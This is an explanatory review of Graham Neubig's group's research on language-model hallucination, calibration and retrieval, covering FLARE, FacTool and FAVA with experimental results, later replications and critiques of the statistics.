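# Graham Neubig's work on factuality, retrieval and hallucination in language models

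## Hallucination, retrieval and calibration: the starting point, 2020 to 2022

Graham Neubig is a computer scientist who studies how computers process human language. According to his Schmidt Sciences profile, he is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute and chief scientist at All Hands AI, the company behind the coding agent OpenHands. Students and collaborators led most of his papers, according to the author lists on his dblp bibliography page.

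Part of Neubig's work aims to make language models state fewer falsehoods, and it led to three methods. FLARE searches for documents when a model's next sentence contains low-probability words, FacTool checks a text after a model has written it, and FILCO removes irrelevant sentences from retrieved documents. These methods build on a few general ideas and three earlier papers from his group.

### Hallucination

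A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks from the likely ones. No step checks whether the sentence is true. The result can read well and still be false, or it can depart from the document that the model had to summarise or translate. Both count as hallucination. Asai (2026) opened *Retrieval and RAG*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon, with an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had credited Asai with real papers that other people wrote.

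Researchers in translation and summarisation used to define hallucination more narrowly, as output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the source text, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Because chatbots often answer without a source text, Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. Factuality failures are statements that conflict with facts about the world or that nobody can verify. Faithfulness failures are departures from what the user supplied, chiefly the documents in the input, though Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and self-contradictions.

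Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the building closes, and the chatbot's input includes last year's leaflet, which gives five o'clock. The museum has since moved closing time to six. The answer "five o'clock" would be faithful to the leaflet but false. A checker that only compared answers with the leaflet would pass it, and would flag the correct answer, "six o'clock", because nothing in the leaflet supports it.

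Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for wrong answers that the model states with confidence, so "I don't know" would not count.

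### Retrieval

A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which gives the model text to use when answering. It goes back to a 2020 paper by researchers at Meta AI, according to a 2026 lecture from the summer-school organiser IRDTA. The user's question first becomes a search query. A retriever, the search component, scores the passages in a collection against that query, either by the words they share or by the closeness of numerical vectors that represent their meaning. It returns the highest-scoring passages, typically between one and 100 from more than a million, according to an estimate in UC Berkeley's *Retrieval and RAG* (2026). Software then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates an answer conditioned on both.

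Goodrich, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, lists the problems that retrieval addresses: facts newer than the training data, private documents, facts in the training data that the model failed to learn, and answers whose correctness a reader cannot judge. Retrieval is not guaranteed to solve any of these problems, because the retrieved passages may be wrong or out of date, and the model may still generate text that they do not support.

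Ordinary RAG also searches only once, before the model starts writing. This works for a short question with a short answer, but a request for a longer answer seldom names everything the answer will need. If a user asks for the history of a bridge, for example, the search returns passages about the bridge, but the answer may later turn to the engineer's earlier career, which the search didn't cover. Multi-hop questions, whose answers combine facts from more than one document, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. To find out where a film's director went to school, a system must first find out who directed it.

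Searching before every sentence would help in both cases, but each search takes time and may bring in irrelevant text. It would be better to search only when the model is about to make a mistake. That requires estimating what the model can already answer correctly, and the early papers from Neubig's group show that this is hard to do.

### What a model appears to know

The LAMA test, from Petroni and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), tests a model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in ___", and scores the model by how highly it ranks the right word. The test had one hand-written sentence for each relation, such as birthplace or religion. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019; journal version 2020), Jiang, Xu and colleagues suspected that some failures came from the wording of that sentence rather than gaps in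 the model's knowledge.

To generate alternative wordings, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both halves of a known fact and kept the words that linked them. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. Using a separate set of facts, they measured which prompts worked best and learned weights for combining the predictions from several of them.

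The test covered 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. BERT-base, a small Google model that predicts missing words, got 31.1% right with the hand-written prompts. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised that to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6%. BERT-large's score went from 32.3% with the hand-written prompts to 43.9% with the weighted combination. Small edits could have large effects, as when changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions added 23.2 percentage points on that relation.

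Part of the gain probably comes from common answers. The answer to more than half of the native-language facts is "French", and a program that always guessed the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% overall. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, BERT-base improved only from 22.8% to 26.6%. Still, a score from a single prompt is a lower bound, because BERT-base would reach 52.6% if a fact counted whenever any prompt produced it.

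Research on current models has returned to this idea. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some variant yields the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every variant yields a confident wrong one. Existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were the hardest errors to correct, even with outside knowledge. The audit raises a problem for work on retrieval, because 15% of the 91 papers concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those (11% of the 91) had never tested whether changing the wording or settings would be enough.

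### Calibration

Using the model's own probabilities to decide whether to trust an answer would be faster than trying 30 paraphrases, if those probabilities were reliable. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a model that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%.

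The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Four fall in the bin for confidence up to 0.5. Their average confidence is 0.3 and one is right, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.25 − 0.30| = 0.05. The other six fall in the upper bin. Their average confidence is 0.9 and three are right, so the gap is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.26, nearly all of it from overconfidence in the upper bin.

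Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, applied this measure to question answering. They mainly studied UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 that other researchers had trained further on question-answering datasets. They calculated the model's confidence in each candidate answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then dividing by the total for all the candidates. Their answer to whether these confidences were reliable was "a relatively emphatic no". Most were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model put essentially all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis.

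On a hard multiple-choice test, UnifiedQA scored 43.7% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.222. The authors calculated ECE by binning every candidate answer, right or wrong. By this measure, an equally accurate model that was always fully confident in one of four options would have an ECE of about 0.28, so UnifiedQA was not much better calibrated.

They then tried several fixes. Margin fine-tuning trains the model until the right answer's score exceeds each wrong one's by a set amount. Temperature scaling leaves the model unchanged and divides the log-probabilities by a constant before normalising them again; a constant of 2 turns a 90–10 split into 75–25. This keeps the candidates in the same order, so accuracy does not change. A third method adds up the probabilities of several wordings of each answer, because wording affects these probabilities too. In one question, "devoted"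 got 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. The last method adds the first three sentences of the most relevant Wikipedia article to the input.

| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy, main test | ECE, main test | Accuracy, hard test | ECE, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 0.095 | 43.7% | 0.222 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 76.9% | 0.057 | 43.1% | 0.144 |
| Margin + temperature | 76.9% | 0.049 | 43.1% | 0.075 |
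| Margin + paraphrased answers | 76.7% | 0.051 | 42.9% | 0.122 |
| Margin + retrieved text | 74.4% | 0.051 | 43.2% | 0.130 |
| All of these together | 74.8% | 0.044 | 43.1% | 0.079 |

The combination more than halved the calibration error on the main test but lowered accuracy by two points, and the row for retrieved text suggests that retrieval caused the loss. Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, reduced the error nearly as much on that test without lowering accuracy, and it did best on the hard test. However, the right temperature varies with the data. Jiang and colleagues fitted a value of 1.35 on one group of datasets, but 1.13 was right for the main test. No repair helped much on questions whose answers the model had to extract from a passage, where the best lowered the ECE from 0.114 to 0.103.

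These results all concern a short list of candidate answers. Jiang and colleagues left out free-form answers because a correct answer can take many forms, which makes it hard to score. FLARE later used low token probabilities as a signal to search, and so relied on a link between probability and correctness that this experiment had not tested in open-ended text.

The "emphatic no" has not held for every later model. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was already better calibrated than the smaller one, with an ECE of 0.067 on the main test before any repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) then reported that models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that calibration improved with model size. Later stages of training can undo this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation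 reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a talk of the same title, Vempala (2025) described the effect on calibration as destructive, because the scoring penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Vempala proposed giving a point for a right answer, nothing for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for a mistake.

### Marking the hallucinated words

Probabilities are an indirect clue to hallucination, but where a source text exists, a program can compare the output with it directly. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for every token of a translation or summary. In their example, a translation changes "Mike" to "Jerry" and adds "happily", which has no counterpart in the source. Both words get the label "hallucinated". The labels concern only faithfulness to the source, so a true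 addition still counts as hallucinated unless a reader could infer it from the source.

Three bilingual annotators marked hallucinated tokens in two systems' translations of 250 Chinese sentences from patents and COVID-19 texts. They marked 11% of the tokens from one system and 18% from the other, but their agreement on individual tokens was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For summarisation, the team reused human labels on four systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Between 38% and 53% of the tokens in each system's summaries were labelled as hallucinated.

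Training a detector takes far more examples than that, so Zhou and colleagues generated them. They deleted some of the words from a correct translation or summary and had BART, a model that restores damaged text, fill the gaps without access to the source. "The firm filed the patent in Japan" might become "The firm filed the patent in March". They then compared the new version with the original word by word, labelled changed words such as "March" as hallucinated, and trained the detector on the labelled examples.

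The detector's F1 averaged about 0.6 over the six test sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that annotators had also marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the detector flagged). On the two translation sets, the detector scored 0.66 and 0.42, against 0.29 and 0.10 for the best simple baseline. On summaries its advantage was slight. It scored 0.55 to 0.66, while a search for matching synonyms in the article scored 0.53 to 0.64. Zhou and colleagues thought this might be because the detector's limited input length cut off part of each article.

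They also used the labels to train better translation systems. In self-training, one system translates new text and a second learns from those translations, including their errors. When the training ignored tokens that the detector had flagged, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 19.3 to 20.3, and the share of hallucinated tokens fell from 10.0% to 6.4%. The fall in hallucinations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same detector chose the tokens to ignore and counted the hallucinations afterwards, whereas BLEU does not depend on the detector.

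The method works only when there is a source text to check the output against. A chatbot's answer to an open question usually has no such source, so a checker must first find evidence, as FacTool did in 2023.

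## FLARE: searching when the model is unsure, 2023 and after

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, short for forward-looking active retrieval. The method searches several times while a model writes a long answer, and it requires no further training of the model. It is "forward-looking" because the model drafts its next sentence, and software uses the draft to decide whether to search and what to search for.

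### How FLARE works

The process begins with an ordinary search on the user's request, and the model writes its first sentence with those documents in its input. FLARE then repeats a loop:

1. The model drafts the next sentence from the request and the answer so far, without any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft becomes part of the answer.
3. Otherwise, software turns the draft into a search query and puts the retrieved documents in front of the request, replacing any from earlier searches.
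4. The model writes the sentence again with the new documents in its input.

In symbols, *x* is the request, *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> the answer so far, *ŝ*<sub>t</sub> the draft, *q*<sub>t</sub> the query and *D* the documents that it returns:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

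The system never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1. Jiang and colleagues used 0.8 on most of their datasets, which is strict because a single token below the threshold triggers a search. If each token in a 20-token sentence independently had a 95% chance of clearing the threshold, only about 36% of drafts (0.95 to the power of 20) would avoid a search.

The draft can be a poor query because it may contain the error that the search should correct. In the paper's example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", although Biden attended the University of Delaware. A search for that sentence might return misleading pages about Pennsylvania. To avoid this, FLARE can delete the tokens whose probability is below another threshold, β, which leaves "Joe Biden attended". Alternatively, it can prompt GPT-3.5-turbo to write a question that the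 doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If a draft has several doubtful phrases, FLARE searches with one question for each and merges the results.

The two kinds of query scored about the same, but masking can miss wrong words. Jiang and colleagues set β at 0.4, so with θ at 0.8, a wrong word with a probability of 0.6 would trigger a search but stay in the query.

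The researchers also tried a variant in which the model writes its own search commands. The prompt contains worked examples, such as a sentence about Ghana's flag that breaks off to search for "Ghana flag red meaning". The model tended to write too few commands, so they raised the probability of the opening bracket that starts each one. Too many commands disrupted the answer, so they also blocked the bracket for a few tokens after each search. Even with these adjustments, the variant scored 42.4% on the main multi-hop test, against 51.0% for the version that checks probabilities.

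### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on up to 500 examples from each of four datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has multi-hop questions such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?" ASQA has ambiguous questions, and a good answer covers every reading. WikiAsp requires summarizing a topic using information from the open web. The scores below are exact match (EM), except those for WikiAsp, which are automatic ratings of factual consistency from UniEval.

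| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 | – | – | – |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

Question decomposition relies on hand-written examples of breaking a question into smaller ones. FLARE did better than this method without needing such examples. On StrategyQA, a single search lowered the score, while FLARE raised it. On ASQA and WikiAsp, FLARE scored only about one point higher than a single search.

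On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of the gain came from changing the search query. When the system ran a search for every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query gave 39.0% and using a draft of the next sentence gave 48.8%. Masking the words the model was unsure of then raised the score to 51.0%. Choosing when to search mattered less, since scores levelled off once FLARE ran searches for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, scores fell when it ran searches for more than half of sentences, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to noise from unnecessary documents. Running searches for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well.

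Some of these leads could be due to chance. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.2 points. FLARE's 11.6-point lead over a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA is more than three times that. Its lead over question decomposition is only 3.2 points, which chance could easily produce. Its 4.4-point lead over no retrieval on StrategyQA is also weak evidence, because that test had just 229 questions and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. These rough estimates treat the scores as independent, but all the methods answered the same questions, so a paired test could be more precise.

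Jiang and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods themselves, keeping everything the same except when each method searched and what it searched for. This makes the comparison of those two choices fairer, but it does not show that FLARE beats the original systems.

The paper presents retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, but most of its scores don't measure hallucination. Exact match checks only whether the final answer is right, so it ignores false statements along the way and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident falsehood. UniEval comes closest to measuring hallucination, and on that metric FLARE beat a single search by one point. Accordingly, the paper claims "superior or competitive" performance on all four tasks, not a measured fall in the rate of false statements.

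Jiang and colleagues also report that FLARE brought no significant gain on two datasets. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations, average about 20 tokens, so they may not need several searches. ELI5 consists of open-ended questions that call for long explanations, and even a single search did not help much there. FLARE also takes more computation than a single search, because the model has to run again after each retrieval and, in a simple implementation, reprocess everything it has already written.

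### Does a low probability mean missing knowledge?

FLARE assumes that language models tend to be well calibrated, and the paper cites three earlier works for this view. One of them, the calibration study by Jiang and colleagues, mostly found the opposite, though its larger models were better calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which the FLARE paper also cites, is better evidence, but its result for multiple-choice questions may not hold for single tokens in free text.

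FLARE can search unnecessarily, because a token can have a low probability just because several wordings are possible. A sentence about Biden might begin with "Biden", "He" or "The president", and each might have a low probability even if the model has every fact right.

The opposite error is worse for factuality, because a confident falsehood triggers no search. If the model had given every token of "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.95, FLARE would have put the sentence in the answer without checking it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documented such errors even on questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations about facts the model knew came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers had low certainty. These figures don't measure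 how often FLARE misses errors, since the experiments used several measures of certainty and covered only facts that the models knew.

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested FLARE's signal more directly. They compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of their measures was AUC, the chance that a method assigns more doubt to a question the model gets wrong than to one it gets right. Random guessing scores 0.5. FLARE scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while averaging the uncertainty over all the tokens of an answer scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

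Token probabilities therefore contain useful information, but FLARE made little use of it. Relying on a single token is probably not the cause, because a method that used only the most uncertain token scored 0.62 to 0.71. FLARE's settings may partly explain the result, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the ones that Jiang and colleagues had chosen for a different model.

Even a perfect measure of what the model doesn't know would not be enough to decide when to search, because the search may find nothing useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) says retrieval is worthwhile when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. FLARE's threshold applies only to the model's uncertainty before the search, not to what the search might return.

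### Later tests of FLARE

The best-known direct successor is DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*. It gives each token a score and searches when any score exceeds a threshold:

$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions at that position, which is high when many tokens are plausible. *a*<sub>max</sub> is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one, a rough sign of how much the rest of the text depends on it. *s* is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for everything else, so an uncertain "the" no longer triggers a search. DRAGIN also builds its query from the words in the whole text that received the most attention, whereas FLARE uses only the draft sentence.

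Su and colleagues tested the timing and the query separately. When every method used the same kind of query, FLARE's timing gave the lowest score of four methods with Llama 2 13B on IIRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, at 12.8% against DRAGIN's 18.7%. When every method used DRAGIN's timing, FLARE's queries came second by exact match. These results fit the original experiments, in which most of the gain came from the query. The threshold also triggered searches far more often with some models than with others. On IIRC, FLARE searched 5.5 times per question with Llama 2 13B and 0.3 times with Vicuna 13B.

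FLARE is still a common baseline. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five datasets in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. The table shows FLARE's results on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, while the other rows give exact match. Su and colleagues' figures are for Llama 2 13B.

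| Test | Dataset | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 | – |
| Su and colleagues | 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.7 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 30.4 |
| Su and colleagues | HotpotQA | 22.3 | 26.3 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 43.0 |
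| Guo and colleagues | 2WikiMultihopQA | 16.4 | 30.0 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | HotpotQA | 23.4 | 34.0 | 21.8 | 34.6 |

Only one of these later rows shows FLARE with a large lead over a single search. FLARE beat a single search on two of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' six datasets, and it needed 2.1 to 5.1 model calls and 1.4 to 4.1 searches per question. The simple uncertainty measures needed at most two calls and one search, and they did better than FLARE on most of the datasets, though not on 2WikiMultihopQA.

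Guo and colleagues reported the lowest scores for FLARE. Averaged over their five datasets, it reached 20.8%, against 25.9% with no retrieval and 28.4% with a search for every question. FLARE searched on 99% of questions, so it was barely selective. In a separate test of its uncertainty signal, 73.8% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 72.2% of all answers.

However, their set-up let each method answer once, search at most once and answer again, which left out FLARE's sentence-by-sentence rewriting. Like Su and colleagues, they were also comparing FLARE with methods of their own. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mainly compared existing techniques, and their results are more favourable to FLARE but still fall well short of the original claim.

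Two other papers tested FLARE on tasks further from its original purpose. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) used labelled cases to check FLARE's decisions about whether to search. FLARE was right 56.5% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 57.2% with the 13-billion version, while the smaller version of the paper's own method was right 85.3% of the time. *Retrieve Only Relevant Tables Whether Few or Many* (2026) used FLARE to find the right tables for questions about databases. FLARE gave correct results for 63.2% of questions on one benchmark and 43.1% on another, compared with 62.8% and 50.7% for Adaptive-RAG, a method that chooses its search strategy in advance.

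### Training the decision

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) objected to running an iterative method on every question. "Paris is the capital of what?" needs no search, while a question about when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg takes four steps of reasoning. Their method uses a small classifier to choose no search, one search or several for each question. To make training data, they ran all three strategies and labelled each question with the simplest one that answered it correctly. If none did, they based the label on whether the question came from a single-hop or a multi-hop dataset. This avoids FLARE's repeated drafting on easy questions, but the classifier has to choose before the model has written anything.

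Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model, *Self-RAG*, to decide when to search as it writes. It generates special tokens that indicate whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the new sentence. GPT-4 supplied example judgements, a smaller model learned to imitate them, and that model labelled the training text. Self-RAG checks the result of a search as well as the need for one, whereas FLARE accepts the rewritten sentence without further checks.

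Reinforcement learning removed the need for such labels. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let a model reason, write a search query, read the results and continue, repeating this as needed up to a limit. The model was rewarded only when its final answer matched the reference. The training loss excluded the retrieved text, so the model learned to write queries and use the results rather than reproduce the documents. Averaged over seven datasets, the relative improvement over standard retrieval methods was 41% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one, but the baselines did not include FLARE.

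Search-R1 resembles the variant of FLARE in which the model wrote its own search commands. Jiang and colleagues could only prompt text-davinci-003 to do this, since they had no way to train it, and found the resulting queries unreliable. Search-R1 trains the model to make searches that lead to correct answers, rather than triggering a search when a token's probability is too low, so it no longer depends on calibration. However, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination.

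Another option is to train the model to state its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues did this with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the model's stated confidence. If its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 0.3 and −0.27 if it states 0.9. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. When the model used its stated confidence to decide whether to search, the average score rose to 41.6%, twice FLARE's, with searches on 48% of questions. This supports FLARE's basic idea of searching when confidence is low, provided that the confidence is trustworthy.

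Stated confidence also avoids a practical problem with FLARE, which needs the probability of every token and the ability to restart the model partway through an answer. Open-weight models allow both, but some commercial services do not. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, name OpenAI's o1 as a model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

Their method divides the model's reasoning into steps, which average 127 tokens, and prompts the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each one. It combines that score with two other signals: how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether alternative continuations agree. On MuSiQue, a hard multi-hop dataset, it reached an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question. A method that searches at fixed intervals reached 65.4% with 3.4 searches. Services like o1's did not allow prompts in the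 middle of the reasoning, so for those the researchers trained a small classifier to estimate confidence from the text. The classifier was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the confidence open models stated.

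## FacTool and its successors: checking text after it is written, 2023 to 2026

FacTool needs only the finished text, so it can check the output of any model, whereas FLARE needs access to a model while the model is writing. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) introduced FacTool in *FACTOOL*, a preprint released that July. Neubig was one of its nine authors, and Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University was the corresponding author.

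Most earlier fact-checking programs started with a claim to check, evidence to check it against, or both. FacTool has to find both itself.

### How FacTool works

FacTool has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from the text.
2. The model turns each claim into queries for an outside tool, such as a search engine.
3. Software sends the queries to the tool.
4. The software collects the results as evidence.
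5. A language model or a simple program compares each claim with the evidence and labels it true or false.

For factual answers, FacTool uses ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) to split the text into claims of no more than 15 words and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense on its own. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then writes two search queries per claim. For "The CEO of twitter is Bill Gates", the queries might be "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". The same model uses the snippets that Google returns to reason about the claim and give a verdict.

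What counts as a claim, and as a true one, depends on the task:

| Task | Claim | Tool | The claim passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | One short statement of fact | Google Search | The model judges that the snippets support it |
| Code | The whole program | Python | Its outputs match those of most of the model's own solutions |
| Arithmetic | One calculation and its result | Python | Python gets the same result |
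| Citations | Title, year and authors | Google Scholar | Title and year match exactly, and the model finds the authors in the real author list |

The check on code is the least direct, because FacTool has no correct program to compare with. The model writes three test inputs and three solutions, and FacTool runs each solution on each input. It treats the most common output for each input as correct, so a correct program fails if most of the model's solutions make the same mistake.

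The citation check confirms only that a paper exists and that its details are correct. It does not assess whether the paper is the right one to cite, which Chern and colleagues left for later work.

### What the experiments found

Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with self-checking, in which a model judges claims without any tools. The self-checking prompt contained either three worked examples or none. ChatGPT wrote all the texts to be checked.

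The test of factual answers used 50 answers containing 233 claims, 56 of them false. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported precision (the share of passed claims that are true) and recall (the share of true claims that pass). The last row shows a hypothetical checker that passes every claim.

| Model | Method | False claims caught, of 56 | True claims wrongly flagged, of 177 | F1 |
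|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | FacTool | 45 | 26 | 89.09 |
| GPT-4 | Self-check, three examples | 34 | 25 | 86.61 |
| GPT-4 | Self-check, no examples | 30 | 27 | 84.99 |
| ChatGPT | FacTool | 43 | 47 | 81.25 |
| ChatGPT | Self-check, three examples | 18 | 33 | 80.23 |
| ChatGPT | Self-check, no examples | 16 | 17 | 84.88 |
| None | Pass every claim | 0 | 0 | 86.34 |

With GPT-4, searching helped FacTool catch 11 more false claims than the better self-check, but FacTool also raised one more false alarm. With ChatGPT, FacTool had a lower F1 than self-checking without examples. Chern and colleagues traced this mainly to reasoning errors. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, citing evidence that a man in San Francisco had created it.

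FacTool with ChatGPT looks better on the counts than on F1. It wrongly flagged 30 more true claims than self-checking without examples, but caught 27 more false ones. The gain is hard to see in F1 because F1 is calculated with true claims as the class to detect, and most of the claims were true. A checker that marked every claim true would have a higher F1 than four of the six real ones but catch no errors.

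On citations, FacTool had a much larger advantage. ChatGPT got 153 of 186 citations wrong. With GPT-4, FacTool caught all 153 and wrongly flagged three of the 33 correct ones, while self-checking with three examples passed 96 of the false citations as genuine. FacTool's F1 score was 95.24, compared with 36.71 for self-checking. FacTool did nearly as well with ChatGPT, with an F1 of 91.80, since looking up a title takes little reasoning. The errors came from matching citations to Google Scholar entries. For example, FacTool rejected a real paper on MDMA-assisted therapy because the cited title was not identical to the one listed there.

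In arithmetic, FacTool with GPT-4 caught all 38 wrong calculations and wrongly flagged five of the 246 correct ones. Yet 53 of the 100 solutions had a wrong final answer, and FacTool passed 20 of those. It checks each calculation but not whether it is the right one for the problem. In one problem, every second glass cost 60% of the $5 price. ChatGPT multiplied the total number of glasses by $5, and FacTool missed the mistake.

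FacTool also has trouble with inconsistent evidence and vague claims. Search results gave Jupiter's density as both 1.33 and 1.326 grams per cubic centimetre, which led the judge to a wrong verdict on a claim that used the rounded figure. The claim that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies may be true on one reading and false on another.

The samples were small, and the authors labelled the factual, arithmetic and citation claims themselves. On factual answers, FacTool with GPT-4 classified 84.1% of claims correctly, compared with 79.8% for the better self-check. This 4.3-point difference amounts to ten claims, and its standard error is about 3.6 points even if all the claims are independent, which claims from the same answer probably aren't. FacTool also raised false alarms on 9 of the 23 answers that contained no false claim.

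Chern and colleagues then used FacTool to rank five chatbots on 60 prompts, treating its verdicts as correct. GPT-4 came first, with 43.3% of its answers free of detected errors, and ChatGPT came second with 36.7%, a difference of four prompts. GPT-4 also powered the checker, so it was partly evaluating its own answers. On the ten coding prompts, the checker compared GPT-4's programs with other solutions GPT-4 had written, so it would have missed mistakes that GPT-4 made consistently.

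None of these experiments tested whether FacTool makes a model's output more accurate. When the judge finds an error in a factual claim, it also suggests a correction, but Chern and colleagues scored only the verdicts.

### FAVA and ZINA: correcting the errors

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, went on to measure corrections. Neubig was a co-author. Their system, FAVA, marks the wrong words, labels the type of error, and edits or deletes them. It uses six types:

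| Type | Meaning | Example from the paper, about the footballer Lionel Messi |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong name, date or similar detail | The wrong day of birth |
| Relation | A wrong link between things | Messi "acquired" the club PSG |
| Sentence | A whole statement that the evidence contradicts | Messi never captained Argentina |
| Invented | Something that does not exist | Messi's "famous airplane kick" |
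| Subjective | An opinion | Messi is the world's best player |
| Unverifiable | A factual statement with no evidence either way | Messi enjoys singing for his family |

This definition covers more than false statements, since it also includes opinions and statements that can't be verified but may be true. By this standard, 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers to 200 prompts contained at least one hallucination, as did 70.2% of those from the smaller of two Llama 2 models. Nearly half of all the errors were entity errors.

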